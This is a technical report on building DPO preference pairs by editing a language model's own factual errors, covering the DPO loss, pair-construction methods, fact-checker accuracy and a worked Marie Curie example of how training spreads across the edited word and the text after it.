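# Corrected chosen responses: preference pairs made by editing a model's own factual errors

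## Preference pairs, DPO and on-policy data

A corrected chosen response is a language model's answer in which a person or another model has changed only the false words. Developers pair the corrected answer with the original and train the model to prefer the corrected one, aiming to reduce the model's false statements.

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one. Nothing in this procedure checks the text against the facts, so a fluent answer can contain plainly false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for any convincing but inaccurate claim. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) studies models that describe pictures and uses it for anything in a description that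 the picture does not support, such as an object that is not there.

A factual claim is a statement that can be true or false by itself, and a long answer contains dozens. Tian and colleagues give the example of a biography that describes the musician Yo-Yo Ma as a flutist born in Paris in 1951. GPT-3.5 splits the text into "atomic" claims, such as his birth year and his birthplace, and a smaller model checks each one against Wikipedia. The answer's score, called FActScore, is the share of claims that pass. Checking by hand is slow and expensive. In a study that Tian and colleagues cite, professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes per biography, and 505 biographies cost about $2,000. Automatic scoring avoids this work, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that a model rewarded for factual precision alone learns to write shorter, less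 detailed answers, because an answer with one correct claim can score as well as an answer with fifty.

A lot depends on whether the input contains the correct fact. It does in grounded tasks, such as describing an image or summarizing a document. In a closed-book task, such as the biographies, the model has only what it stored in its weights during training. If a corrector changes "three dogs" to "two dogs" in a caption, the model can in principle get the right number from the picture, but changing 1951 to 1955 in a biography supplies a date that the model may never have stored. Grounded answers are also easier to check, because anyone with the same input can do it. *HII-DPO* (2026), a method for models that describe images, runs an object detector over the picture and counts an answer as hallucinated when it mentions something the detector cannot find.

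### The DPO loss

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and one marked rejected. The older way to use such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. It then trains the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one loss, computed directly on the pairs, pursues the same objective without a reward model. For a single pair the DPO loss is

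$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)
$$

and training minimizes its average over all pairs. The symbols are these:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer ("w" for winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one ("l" for loser).
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens.
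- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to the same answer. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before DPO.
- $\Delta(y)$ is the distance that training has moved the log-probability of $y$ from its value in the reference: positive if the answer has become more likely, negative if less.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
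- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how tightly training ties the model to its reference.

The quantity $\Delta$ is the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and it follows from the RLHF objective. RLHF maximizes a reward $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the model and its reference. The exact solution $\pi$ multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model of comparisons assumes that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Substituting the reward into this probability cancels the prompt term, and the negative logarithm of the result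 is the loss above.

A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model because the probabilities don't have to move as far. For the loss to give the chosen answer a 0.9 probability of being preferred, the ratio of chosen to rejected probability must grow to $9^{1/\beta}$ times its value under the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, that factor is $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. At 0.5, which they used for summarization, it is 81. A factor of billions is less extreme than it sounds, since these are probabilities of whole texts and many small changes in token probabilities multiply.

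### Why every pair starts at log 2

Rafailov and colleagues start the model and its reference from the same weights, taken from a model already trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Before the first update, the two therefore give every text the same probability, so $\Delta(y_w)$ and $\Delta(y_l)$ are both 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log \tfrac12 = \log 2 \approx 0.693$.

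When DPO training starts from the reference model, the initial loss on every pair is $\log 2$, however probable either answer is. Suppose the model gives the rejected answer a log-probability of −80 and the chosen one −120, which makes the chosen answer less likely by a factor of $e^{40}$. The loss is $\log 2$, and it would be the same if the two numbers were swapped or the chosen answer were a string of random letters. As training proceeds, the loss depends only on how far each log-probability has moved from its starting value. If training brings the chosen answer to −118 and the rejected one to −81, the argument of $\sigma$ at $\beta = 0.1$ is $0.1 \times (2 + 1) = 0.3$ and the loss falls to about 0.55.

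The loss at the start of training therefore doesn't show whether the model would ever write the chosen answers itself. Neither does the weight of each pair in the gradient. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that this weight is 0.5 before any update, for plausible and implausible answers alike. Developers can only tell how plausible a chosen answer is by checking its probability under the reference model directly.

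Some variants of DPO start from a different loss. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) subtract a fixed margin whenever the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one is not, so those pairs begin with a higher loss. But the margin is the same for all such pairs, so their starting loss still doesn't depend on how likely either text is.

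### Three ways to obtain pairs

General preference data doesn't reliably favor true answers. Chaduvula and colleagues observe that when the question is the capital of Australia, annotators may prefer a confident sentence about Sydney to a bare "Canberra". They also trained seven models with ordinary DPO, without factuality labels, and the rate of noticeably wrong answers rose in five of them. In Qwen2-7B it rose from 18.2% to 23.8%. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. Still, improving factuality with DPO requires preference pairs built for that purpose.

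Suppose a model writes that Yo-Yo Ma is a flutist born in 1951, when he is actually a cellist born in 1955. The table gives an invented example of each way to build a preference pair for this prompt.

| Kind of pair | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist, born in 1951 in Paris. | Yo-Yo Ma, born in 1951 in Paris, is a renowned flutist. |
| Injected-error | Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist, born in 1955 in Paris. | Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist, born in 1955 in Vienna. |
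| Corrected | Yo-Yo Ma, born in 1955 in Paris, is a renowned cellist. | Yo-Yo Ma, born in 1951 in Paris, is a renowned flutist. |

For a sampled pair, the developer draws several answers from the model, scores them and marks the better one as chosen. Tian and colleagues drew ten biographies per person and paired every two whose scores differed, giving up to 45 pairs. *FLAME* (2024) uses the same method. Chen and colleagues kept only the pair with the widest gap in factual precision for each prompt, provided the two lengths differed by no more than about 10%. Without that length filter, DPO teaches brevity, because more factual answers tend to be shorter. Sampling is also current practice in general training. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes drawing four answers per prompt, scoring them with a judge model and pairing the best with the worst.

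Sampling can miss an error, as the table shows. Both answers give the wrong year, so the pair gives DPO no signal against it. A chosen answer can also score higher overall while containing a false claim that the rejected one lacks, and DPO then makes that claim more likely along with the rest of the answer. *Mask-DPO* (2025) deals with this by labelling every sentence as true or false and excluding from the loss the false sentences in the chosen answer and the true ones in the rejected answer.

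Developers make an injected-error pair by adding errors to a good answer. Chaduvula and colleagues prompt a language model to add plausible false claims to correct responses. In *TrueBrief* (2026), which concerns summaries, a program swaps some of the named entities in a good summary for related but false ones. This takes little work, and the chosen answer is as accurate as the original text. But the added error may be one the model does not make. If a model always gives Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace correctly as Paris but says he plays the flute, a pair that rejects Vienna as his birthplace does little to improve it and leaves the flute error in place. Yang and colleagues make this objection, arguing that such training raises the probability of the good answer but neither identifies the model's own hallucinations nor makes them much rarer.

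A corrected pair starts from an answer the model itself wrote. Yu and colleagues had human annotators rewrite the hallucinated segments of image descriptions and leave the rest unchanged.

The boundaries between these types of pairs are not sharp. *HII-DPO* uses pairs of sampled answers that share an opening and diverge at one sentence, which is true in one answer and false in the other. These come close to corrected pairs without any editing. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) describes a scheme that injects errors by replacing sentences of the preferred answer with ones that start from a template such as "In the background" and then mention an object that is not in the picture.

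### The case for correcting

The main attraction of a corrected pair is that it trains the model against errors it actually makes. Two studies offer indirect support for this, though neither used corrected pairs. In the captioning experiments of *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025), negative examples built to reflect the trained model's own hallucinations worked better than negatives written by GPT-4o. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, reports that these models have more difficulty with errors that arise naturally than with errors a model was prompted to make. If planted errors are easier to spot, a model trained on them might learn to avoid that kind of error and keep making its usual ones.

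The other advantage of editing is that it isolates the error. Yu and colleagues write the difference between a preferred and an inferior answer as a sum, $Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$. Here $Y_p$ is the desired behaviour, such as truthfulness, $Y_s$ is shallow bias that happens to accompany the preferred answers, such as a preference for certain words, and $Y_n$ is the random variation between ways of saying the same thing. Two answers sampled separately differ in all three. A model that fits $Y_s$ learns the bias instead of the desired behaviour, and $Y_n$ is noise that takes more data to average out. Correcting a few segments of one text ideally leaves only $Y_p$.

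They also illustrate a practical advantage of corrections with a picture that contains a clock. Annotators cannot agree on which of two long descriptions is better because each gets some things right. Even a clear preference would not give the model the correct time on the clock, whereas a correction would.

This matters more as answers get longer. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) notes that hallucinated content is often a small part of an otherwise faithful response. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that standard DPO compares whole answers, so a single mistake in a long chain of reasoning counts against the entire output. In a corrected pair, the faithful part appears in both the chosen and the rejected response.

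Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) argue in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* that the quality of the chosen text matters more than that of the rejected text. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of a poor chosen answer takes probability from better answers. Mistakenly lowering the probability of a good answer does less harm because many other good ones remain. They therefore drop any pair whose chosen answer scores below what the model currently writes. A corrected answer does well on facts by this standard, but in every other respect, such as style, completeness and relevance, it is only as good as the model's original answer.

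### Two senses of "on-policy"

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the system that chooses actions. Here the policy is the language model, and its actions are tokens. Strictly, data are on-policy only if the current policy produced them, so they stop being on-policy once an update changes the policy. Because DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, its data can be on-policy only at the start of training. Chen and colleagues use "on-policy" in roughly this sense, for responses that the model generated itself.

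Yang and colleagues mention the strict sense and then adopt a looser one. They count an answer as on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above a small threshold $\epsilon$, whoever wrote it. An answer typed by a person can therefore qualify, and one sampled from the model might not if it includes a token the model rarely produces. Every long text is improbable. For example, a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ for the whole. So "fairly high" has to mean high for a text of that length, and the natural comparison is with other answers the model gives to the same prompt.

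The model wrote the rejected response in a corrected pair, so that response is on-policy. The chosen response has been edited, but it can still be on-policy in the sense of being likely under the model, depending on the few words that changed. If "cellist" was the model's second choice, with a probability of 30%, the model could have written the corrected sentence on another draw. If it gave "1955" a probability of one in ten thousand, it would almost never write the corrected sentence, even though that sentence is fluent and nearly identical to the original. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO learns very little from chosen responses that have such low probability under the reference model.

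## How a corrected pair is made

To make a corrected pair, a developer samples an answer from the model, splits it into claims, finds the false ones, edits the text and checks the result. Suppose the model has written this sentence:

> Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903, shared with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel.

Curie won two Nobel Prizes. She shared the 1903 prize in Physics with her husband Pierre and with Becquerel, and she won the 1911 prize in Chemistry alone. The model mixed them up by writing that she shared the 1903 prize in Chemistry. Changing "Chemistry" to "Physics" corrects the sentence. Changing "1903" to "1911" also replaces a single word and gives the Chemistry prize its right year, but it would leave a false sentence in the chosen answer because she did not share that prize.

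### Splitting the answer and finding the error

Collecting the model's answers is the simple step. In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) had models describe images using beam search, which looks for a highly probable text instead of drawing tokens at random. The errors they collected are therefore ones the model makes in its most probable descriptions. An answer without errors gives no pair, since there is nothing to edit.

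Next, a program splits the answer into claims. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to split 170 answers into 1,913 claims, about 11 per answer. The answers came from language models asked about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Llama-3-8B also replaced pronouns with names and restored relations of time, cause and comparison that would otherwise be lost in the splitting.

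The Curie sentence shows why those relations matter. Splitting it too finely yields "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry", "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903" and "Marie Curie shared a Nobel Prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel", which are all true. The error is in the combination of field and year, so a checker can only catch it in a claim that contains both. Splitting too coarsely also causes problems. In its error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the model repeatedly accepted claims with several parts because the evidence supported some of the parts.

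Splitters otherwise do well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors compared 410 extracted claims with the answers they came from. One claim misstated its answer, and the splitter had missed three claims. But this kind of test only checks whether each claim matches the answer, so the three harmless claims about Curie would pass.

A checker, either a person or a model, then looks for evidence on each claim. Niwa and colleagues' annotators labelled 13% of the claims as refuted and 29% as lacking enough information to decide, or roughly 1.5 refuted and more than three undecided claims per answer. They judged every claim as of a stated date because the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time, and a correction can go out of date too.

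For each refuted claim, the annotators also marked the false words. In the Curie sentence they have to choose which words to mark, because neither "Chemistry" nor "1903" is wrong by itself. An editor who wants to keep the other winners has to change the field to Physics. But if the user asked when Curie won the Chemistry prize, that edit makes a true sentence that doesn't answer the question, and the right correction is to change the year and remove the other winners. An editor therefore needs to know which claim answers the prompt. In the data of Niwa and colleagues, only a quarter of the claims answered it directly.

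### Checking the edited text

After an edit, someone has to check the unchanged words too. For example, an edited sentence might correctly say that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 but still give her two co-winners, when she won it alone. A checker that looks only at the edited claim would pass that sentence.

*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that re-checks the whole answer after each edit. The system splits the answer into claims, retrieves web pages for each one and estimates how likely it is to be true from the passages that support or contradict it. A language model then receives the original answer, the claims that failed and the evidence, and writes a new version. The system scores this version from scratch and keeps it only if the share of supported claims has risen. It repeats the loop until the score reaches a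 threshold or stops improving. Re-scoring would catch the bad Curie edit if the system split the answer into claims correctly. But the score is an average, so a version that repairs two false claims and breaks a true one can still pass.

In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check facts by splitting an answer into claims, searching for evidence and labelling each claim as supported or unsupported. They picked cases from the model's own transcripts where it had found enough evidence for the right label but still gave the wrong one. They changed only the label, in both places where it appears. This one-word edit is safe because the new label agrees with the evidence above it. Of the 794 pairs, 405 change "supported" to "unsupported" and 389 do the reverse, which keeps the model from improving its score by labelling every claim unsupported. In the fact-checker built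 on Qwen2.5-7B, training on these pairs cut the share of unsupported claims it accepted from 38.5% to 34.2%.

### Replacing, deleting and hedging

Once the editor has found the false words, there are several things to do with them.

| Operation | Edited sentence | What the pair favors |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, shared with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. | the right field over the wrong one |
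| Delete | Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903, shared with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. | leaving the field out |
| Hedge | Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903, shared with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, though I am not sure in which field. | admitting doubt about the field |

Replacing an error with the correct fact is the only edit that adds that fact to the training data, and the editor has to know it. Whether the trained model can use a fact it hadn't learned before this training is a separate question.

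Deleting a claim takes less knowledge than correcting it, because the editor only needs to know that the claim is wrong or that nobody can confirm it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' system corrects the claims it finds false and removes those it can't verify. In the answers that Niwa and colleagues collected, undecided claims outnumbered refuted ones by more than two to one, so a system with this rule would delete claims more often than it corrected them. Some of the deleted claims would be true. A model trained on many such pairs should also learn to write shorter answers, as models do when rewarded for precision alone.

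Hedging corrects a false claim by replacing it with a statement of uncertainty on the same topic. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to split answers into claims, check them, turn some of the refuted ones into statements of uncertainty and reassemble the text. They used this version as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. In a second set of pairs, they chose the original over a worse version that hedges true claims and leaves false ones unchanged, to teach the model not to hedge claims it would get right. DPO alone did not get the model to express uncertainty effectively, so they first fine-tuned it on the hedged answers. After both stages, the average number of incorrect claims in Llama-3-8B's biographies fell from 20.4 to 4.8.

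Some of that gain comes from making fewer definite claims, since the accuracy score counts only those and hedging a difficult claim removes it from the calculation. The researchers asked the model a short direct question about each hedged fact and counted the hedge as justified if the model got it wrong. On biographies 71% of the hedges were justified, but on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, only 47.5% were. A hedge is honest only if the model doesn't know the fact. Fact-checking one sampled answer can't establish this, because the model may write "Chemistry" in one answer and "Physics" in the next.

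### Human editors: the DeFacto dataset

In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to correct news summaries written by the summarization model PEGASUS, changing as little as possible. The resulting dataset, DeFacto, is older than DPO and was made to train models that edit summaries. But a developer could use each faulty summary and its corrected version as a corrected pair for PEGASUS.

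An annotator first decided whether the article supported the whole summary. If it didn't, they classified the error as intrinsic (the summary misreads the article) or extrinsic (it adds something the article doesn't contain). They then explained the judgment, picked a sentence from the article as evidence, wrote an instruction for the correction and carried it out with minimal changes. The instructions followed templates for removing, adding, replacing, modifying or rewriting information, plus a template for everything else. Of 2,561 summaries, 71% contained an error. Removing and replacing were the most frequent instructions, and faulty summaries needed about 1.5 instructions on average. Liu and colleagues contradict themselves on whether annotators more often used removal or replacement instructions for extrinsic errors. They report replacement in one passage, but removal in another passage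 and a figure caption.

In one example, the summary said that a disputed scene of an iguana escaping from snakes came from the BBC series *Planet Earth II*. The annotator removed the title because the article being summarized did not mention it, although the scene did appear in that series. The edit is right for a summary, which may only contain what its source supports. But using this pair to train for general accuracy would teach the model to leave out a true fact.

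The edits were small. Liu and colleagues measured the word overlap between the edited summaries and the originals with ROUGE-1 and got a score of 76, where identical texts get 100. The edited summaries were also shorter and took more of their wording from the article. Their score on DAE, an automatic measure of consistency, rose from 0.69 to 0.90.

People agreed less on where the errors were. Liu and colleagues had extra annotators redo 100 summaries and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.53 on whether a summary contained any error and only 0.19 for intrinsic errors. Different people's corrections of the same summary scored about 72 against one another. A faulty sentence often has several possible small corrections, as the Curie sentence does, and a dataset with one annotator per text records only one.

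Liu and colleagues also tested model editors on the faulty summaries, with and without the human instructions. With the instructions, T0pp, an 11-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on the dataset, came close to the human edits, scoring 89 on ROUGE-1 against them and matching their DAE score. Without the instructions, it improved consistency much less, and its output was hardly closer to the human edits than the uncorrected summaries were. GPT-3.5, which they did not fine-tune, nearly matched the human consistency score without instructions, but it scored only 37 on ROUGE-1 against the human edits because it wrote new summaries instead of editing the faulty ones. When they asked GPT-3.5 to write the instructions itself, it answered in 24% of cases that the summary needed no editing, although every summary had an error.

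This suggests that finding the error is harder for a model than making the edit. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current model would probably follow a request for minimal changes much better, but it is unclear whether it would also find the errors.

### GPT-4 as editor: HA-DPO

Zhao and colleagues replaced the human annotator with GPT-4 in hallucination-aware DPO (HA-DPO). They had the model write a detailed description of each of 2,000 images from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people have described many regions of each image. GPT-4 received the model's description and the region annotations, judged each sentence as correct, hallucinated or impossible to judge, and rewrote the hallucinated ones. Because it worked from the annotations, it could not tell an invented detail from one that the annotators had left out.

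In one published example, about a group of skiers, GPT-4 rejected a sentence about the blue sky because no annotation mentioned the sky. It also rejected the statement that snow covered the slope, but then wrote in the corrected version that the skiers were on a snowy hill. It mostly replaced the rejected sentences with other facts from the annotations, such as a woman smiling at the camera, rather than repairing them. It also reworded the last sentence, which it had judged correct.

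By this point the chosen description contains a lot of GPT-4's writing and the rejected one contains none. Zhao and colleagues worried that DPO would teach the model to prefer GPT-4's style instead of accurate descriptions. They added a step in which GPT-4 rewrites both texts, three times each, without changing their content, so that the two would match in style and differ only in accuracy. The step also tripled the data, to 6,000 accurate and 6,000 hallucinated descriptions. About 10,000 question-and-answer pairs made from the descriptions brought the total to roughly 16,000.

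Rewriting the pairs makes training more stable, especially at low $\beta$. Zhao and colleagues measured repetition by the share of four-word sequences in the model's text that were distinct. The share was 98% for the original MiniGPT-4. After DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, it was 90% with rewriting and 26% without it, so the model trained without rewriting mostly repeated itself. At $\beta = 1$, which keeps the model closer to the original, the shares were 95% with rewriting and 92% without it.

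But after the rewrite, the pairs are no longer minimal. GPT-4 paraphrases the chosen and rejected texts separately, so they differ in almost every sentence, and the random variation in wording that Yu and colleagues wanted to remove comes back. The rejected answer also now states the model's errors in GPT-4's words. The styles may still differ too. In the skier example, the first rewrite of the rejected description has about 80 words of rather ornate prose, while the first rewrite of the chosen one has about 40 plain words.

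The extra step was needed mainly because GPT-4 changed more than the false words, whereas Yu and colleagues' annotators changed only those. Yang, Luo and colleagues also use a model, GPT-4V, as the editor in their on-policy scheme.

HA-DPO's gains vary by test. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose from 51% to 86% on the easiest part. The model had been answering yes to nearly 99% of those questions, so a large part of the gain could come from answering yes less often. In long descriptions, its share of sentences with a hallucination fell only from 47.3% to 44.4%, and two other models improved by 2.1 and 2.7 points.

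### How often detectors and editors fail

An error that the detector misses stays in both answers, like the wrong birth year in the sampled pair about Yo-Yo Ma. The detector does more damage when it flags a true statement, because the editor changes or removes the statement and DPO trains the model to prefer the edited answer.

Automatic checkers often miss errors. Zheng and colleagues compared checkers on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels for each claim, and measured how many unsupported claims each one accepted as supported. The table gives some of their results.

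| Checker | Searches for evidence | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no | 89.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | no | 42.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 41.2% |
| SAFE, with GPT-4.1 | yes | 65.6% |
| FActScore, with GPT-4.1 | yes | 47.4% |
| VeriFastScore | yes | 36.3% |
| EAVer, from Qwen3-8B | yes | 35.9% |

A claim can be unsupported and still be true. On the other hand, the comparison only covers claims that the checker extracted in roughly the same words as the annotators, so errors that a checker never extracted don't count against it. Even the best checker accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. If it missed false claims at that rate and independently of one another, about 59% of answers with two false claims would keep at least one after correction.

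Some of these misses come from the search for evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that language models checked claims 14 to 22 percentage points more accurately when given the right evidence than when given the results of a simple word-matching search. More evidence can also mislead. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a search on the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 returns pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922. Pages about Curie would mislead in the same way, since they mention two prizes, two fields and two years.

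All six language models that Niwa and colleagues tested as checkers were also less accurate on claims that answered the question directly, where a correction matters most, than on supplementary ones. Human checkers are the alternative, but the human labels in that study cost about $7.50 per claim, or about $85 for an average answer. Liu and colleagues paid $1.20 to $2 per assignment, which covered finding and correcting the errors in one short summary with the source article at hand.

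The most direct figures on the editing step come from a small human evaluation by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, in which people compared original and corrected answers in 30 tasks. The system corrected 67% of the false claims and undercorrected 26%. It preserved only 61% of the true claims and lost 28%. Answers contained 2.3 false and 4.4 true claims on average, so the average correction left 0.6 false claims insufficiently corrected and lost 1.2 true ones. This system rewrites the whole answer, so an editor told to change only the false words should lose fewer true claims. The automatic scores were much more favorable. With Llama-3.3-70B, precision rose from 0.78 to 0.97, but the same model both made the corrections and checked them.

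Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also tested whether several correction systems preserve the meaning of true claims. They gave the systems 100 true claims, each with some evidence for it and some against, and another language model judged whether the output still meant the same. By this measure, the best system preserved the meaning of 87% of the claims with one underlying model and of 77% and 78% with two others. When a system relied only on its own memory, the figure was between 17% and 30%.

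Correction can also make longer, mostly right answers less accurate. On questions from a history forum, the original answers had an average factual precision above 89%. FactCorrector kept that level or raised it slightly, while most of the other systems lowered it. gpt-oss-120b did worst when correcting from memory, with a relative change in precision of −0.49 on a scale from −2 to 2.

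## What DPO learns from two nearly identical answers

Suppose the editor correctly changes "Chemistry" to "Physics" in the Curie sentence and leaves every other word alone. The DPO loss contains the probability of each whole sentence, so it isn't obvious how much of the training affects the changed word. The derivation below starts from the loss and is original to this report, and the probabilities in the examples are invented.

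### Prefix, span and suffix

Both sentences have three parts. The prefix $a$ is the text before the edit ("Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in"). The edited span is the correct word $c$ in the chosen sentence ("Physics") and the false word $f$ in the rejected one ("Chemistry"). The suffix $z$ is the text after the edit ("in 1903, shared with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel."). The chosen answer is $a\,c\,z$ and the rejected answer is $a\,f\,z$.

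The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, each given the text before it, so $\Delta$ splits along the same cuts. Write $\Delta(u \mid v)$ for how far training has moved the log-probability of a piece $u$ that follows the text $v$. Then

$$
\Delta(y_w) = \Delta(a) + \Delta(c\mid a) + \Delta(z\mid a\,c), \qquad \Delta(y_l) = \Delta(a) + \Delta(f\mid a) + \Delta(z\mid a\,f)
$$

and the difference, which is all that the loss depends on, is

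$$
\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) = \underbrace{\Delta(c\mid a) - \Delta(f\mid a)}_{\text{span contrast}} + \underbrace{\Delta(z\mid a\,c) - \Delta(z\mid a\,f)}_{\text{suffix contrast}}
$$

The prefix cancels exactly. Its tokens and context are the same in both answers, so the model gives it the same probability in each at every stage of training. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove the same cancellation in *TAB-PO* for pairs of structured records that differ in a few labels. They also point out that if the model gives a correct word in the prefix a low probability, DPO does nothing to raise it.

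In the span contrast, "Physics" and "Chemistry" are alternatives for the same position. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a token's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens. If each word is a single token, the two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. DPO therefore pushes the score of "Physics" up and that of "Chemistry" down equally, and it does not directly push any other token's score.

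*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) includes a version of DPO that treats each edit as its own preference pair, with the text before the edit as the prompt and no suffix. Ordinary DPO keeps the suffix in the loss. The paper's main method only trains the model to produce the correction, and a comparison with the DPO version is left to future work.

### The Curie sentence in numbers

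Suppose the model starts with these probabilities.

| Text so far | Continuation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in | Physics | 0.30 |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in | Chemistry | 0.60 |
| … in Physics | in 1903, shared with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. | 0.40 |
| … in Chemistry | in 1903, shared with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. | 0.10 |

The suffix is less likely after "Chemistry" because of the year. The model gives 1903 a probability of 0.80 after "Physics" but only 0.20 after "Chemistry", where it gives 1911 a probability of 0.70. The rest of the suffix has a probability of 0.50 in both cases.

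The edited word, "Physics", starts out half as likely as "Chemistry", so the ratio between them must more than double before "Physics" becomes the model's top choice. If training moves the two scores by equal and opposite amounts, both words reach about 0.45 at that point. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an unchanged suffix, the loss has by then fallen only from 0.693 to 0.659. The pair's weight in the gradient has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.48, so DPO keeps pushing the model almost as hard as at the start.

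That helps, but a program that samples words from these probabilities would still write "Chemistry" nearly half the time. For "Physics" to be nine times as likely as "Chemistry", the ratio of their probabilities must grow 18-fold from its starting value. The two probabilities are then about 0.84 and 0.09, and the loss is 0.56. In a real model, an update also changes the scores of other words, so the loss can fall even when both words become less likely, as long as the probability of "Chemistry" falls by a larger factor. This is called likelihood displacement.

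The suffix complicates this. Multiplying along each sentence gives $0.30 \times 0.40 = 0.12$ for the chosen continuation and $0.60 \times 0.10 = 0.06$ for the rejected one. The model already finds the true sentence twice as likely as the false one, although "Chemistry" is its first choice for the next word. By Bayes' rule,

$$
\frac{\pi(c\mid a)\,\pi(z\mid a\,c)}{\pi(f\mid a)\,\pi(z\mid a\,f)} = \frac{\pi(c\mid a,z)}{\pi(f\mid a,z)}
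$$

The right-hand side is the odds of the two words given the text on both sides of the gap. That text includes 1903 and Becquerel, which make "Physics" the better guess. DPO increases these odds, but the model has to choose the field before it writes the year, so its choice depends on the odds given the prefix alone.

This leaves two ways to lower the loss: make "Physics" likelier relative to "Chemistry", or leave those two probabilities alone and make the suffix less likely after "Chemistry". If the probability of 1903 after "Chemistry" falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the probability of the suffix falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The loss is again 0.659, the same as when the two fields became equally likely, but "Chemistry" is still the top choice and twice as likely as "Physics".

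In this example, lowering the probability of 1903 after "Chemistry" would do little harm. The other years gain in proportion to the probability they had, so 1911 rises from 0.70 to about 0.79. The model becomes more likely to give the right year for the Chemistry prize, although neither answer contains that fact.

The problem is worse when the text after the error is unrelated to it. Suppose the model writes "Yo-Yo Ma is a flutist born in Paris" and the editor changes only the instrument. DPO then lowers the probability of "born in Paris" after "flutist". A model that learned only this would still call him a flutist and would start getting his birthplace wrong too, even though its loss had fallen.

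### How much of the training reaches the suffix

DPO pushes harder on suffix tokens that the model is less sure of. Each edited word gets a push of size 1 on its score, and a suffix token with probability $p$ gets a push of size $1 - p$. The push is upward after the correct word and downward after the false one, so "1903" gets +0.20 after "Physics" and −0.80 after "Chemistry". "Becquerel" after "Henri" gets almost no push because its probability is near 1 in both sentences. Predictable words therefore add little to the suffix contrast, while names, dates and numbers that the model is unsure of add a lot, and a long factual answer has many of these.

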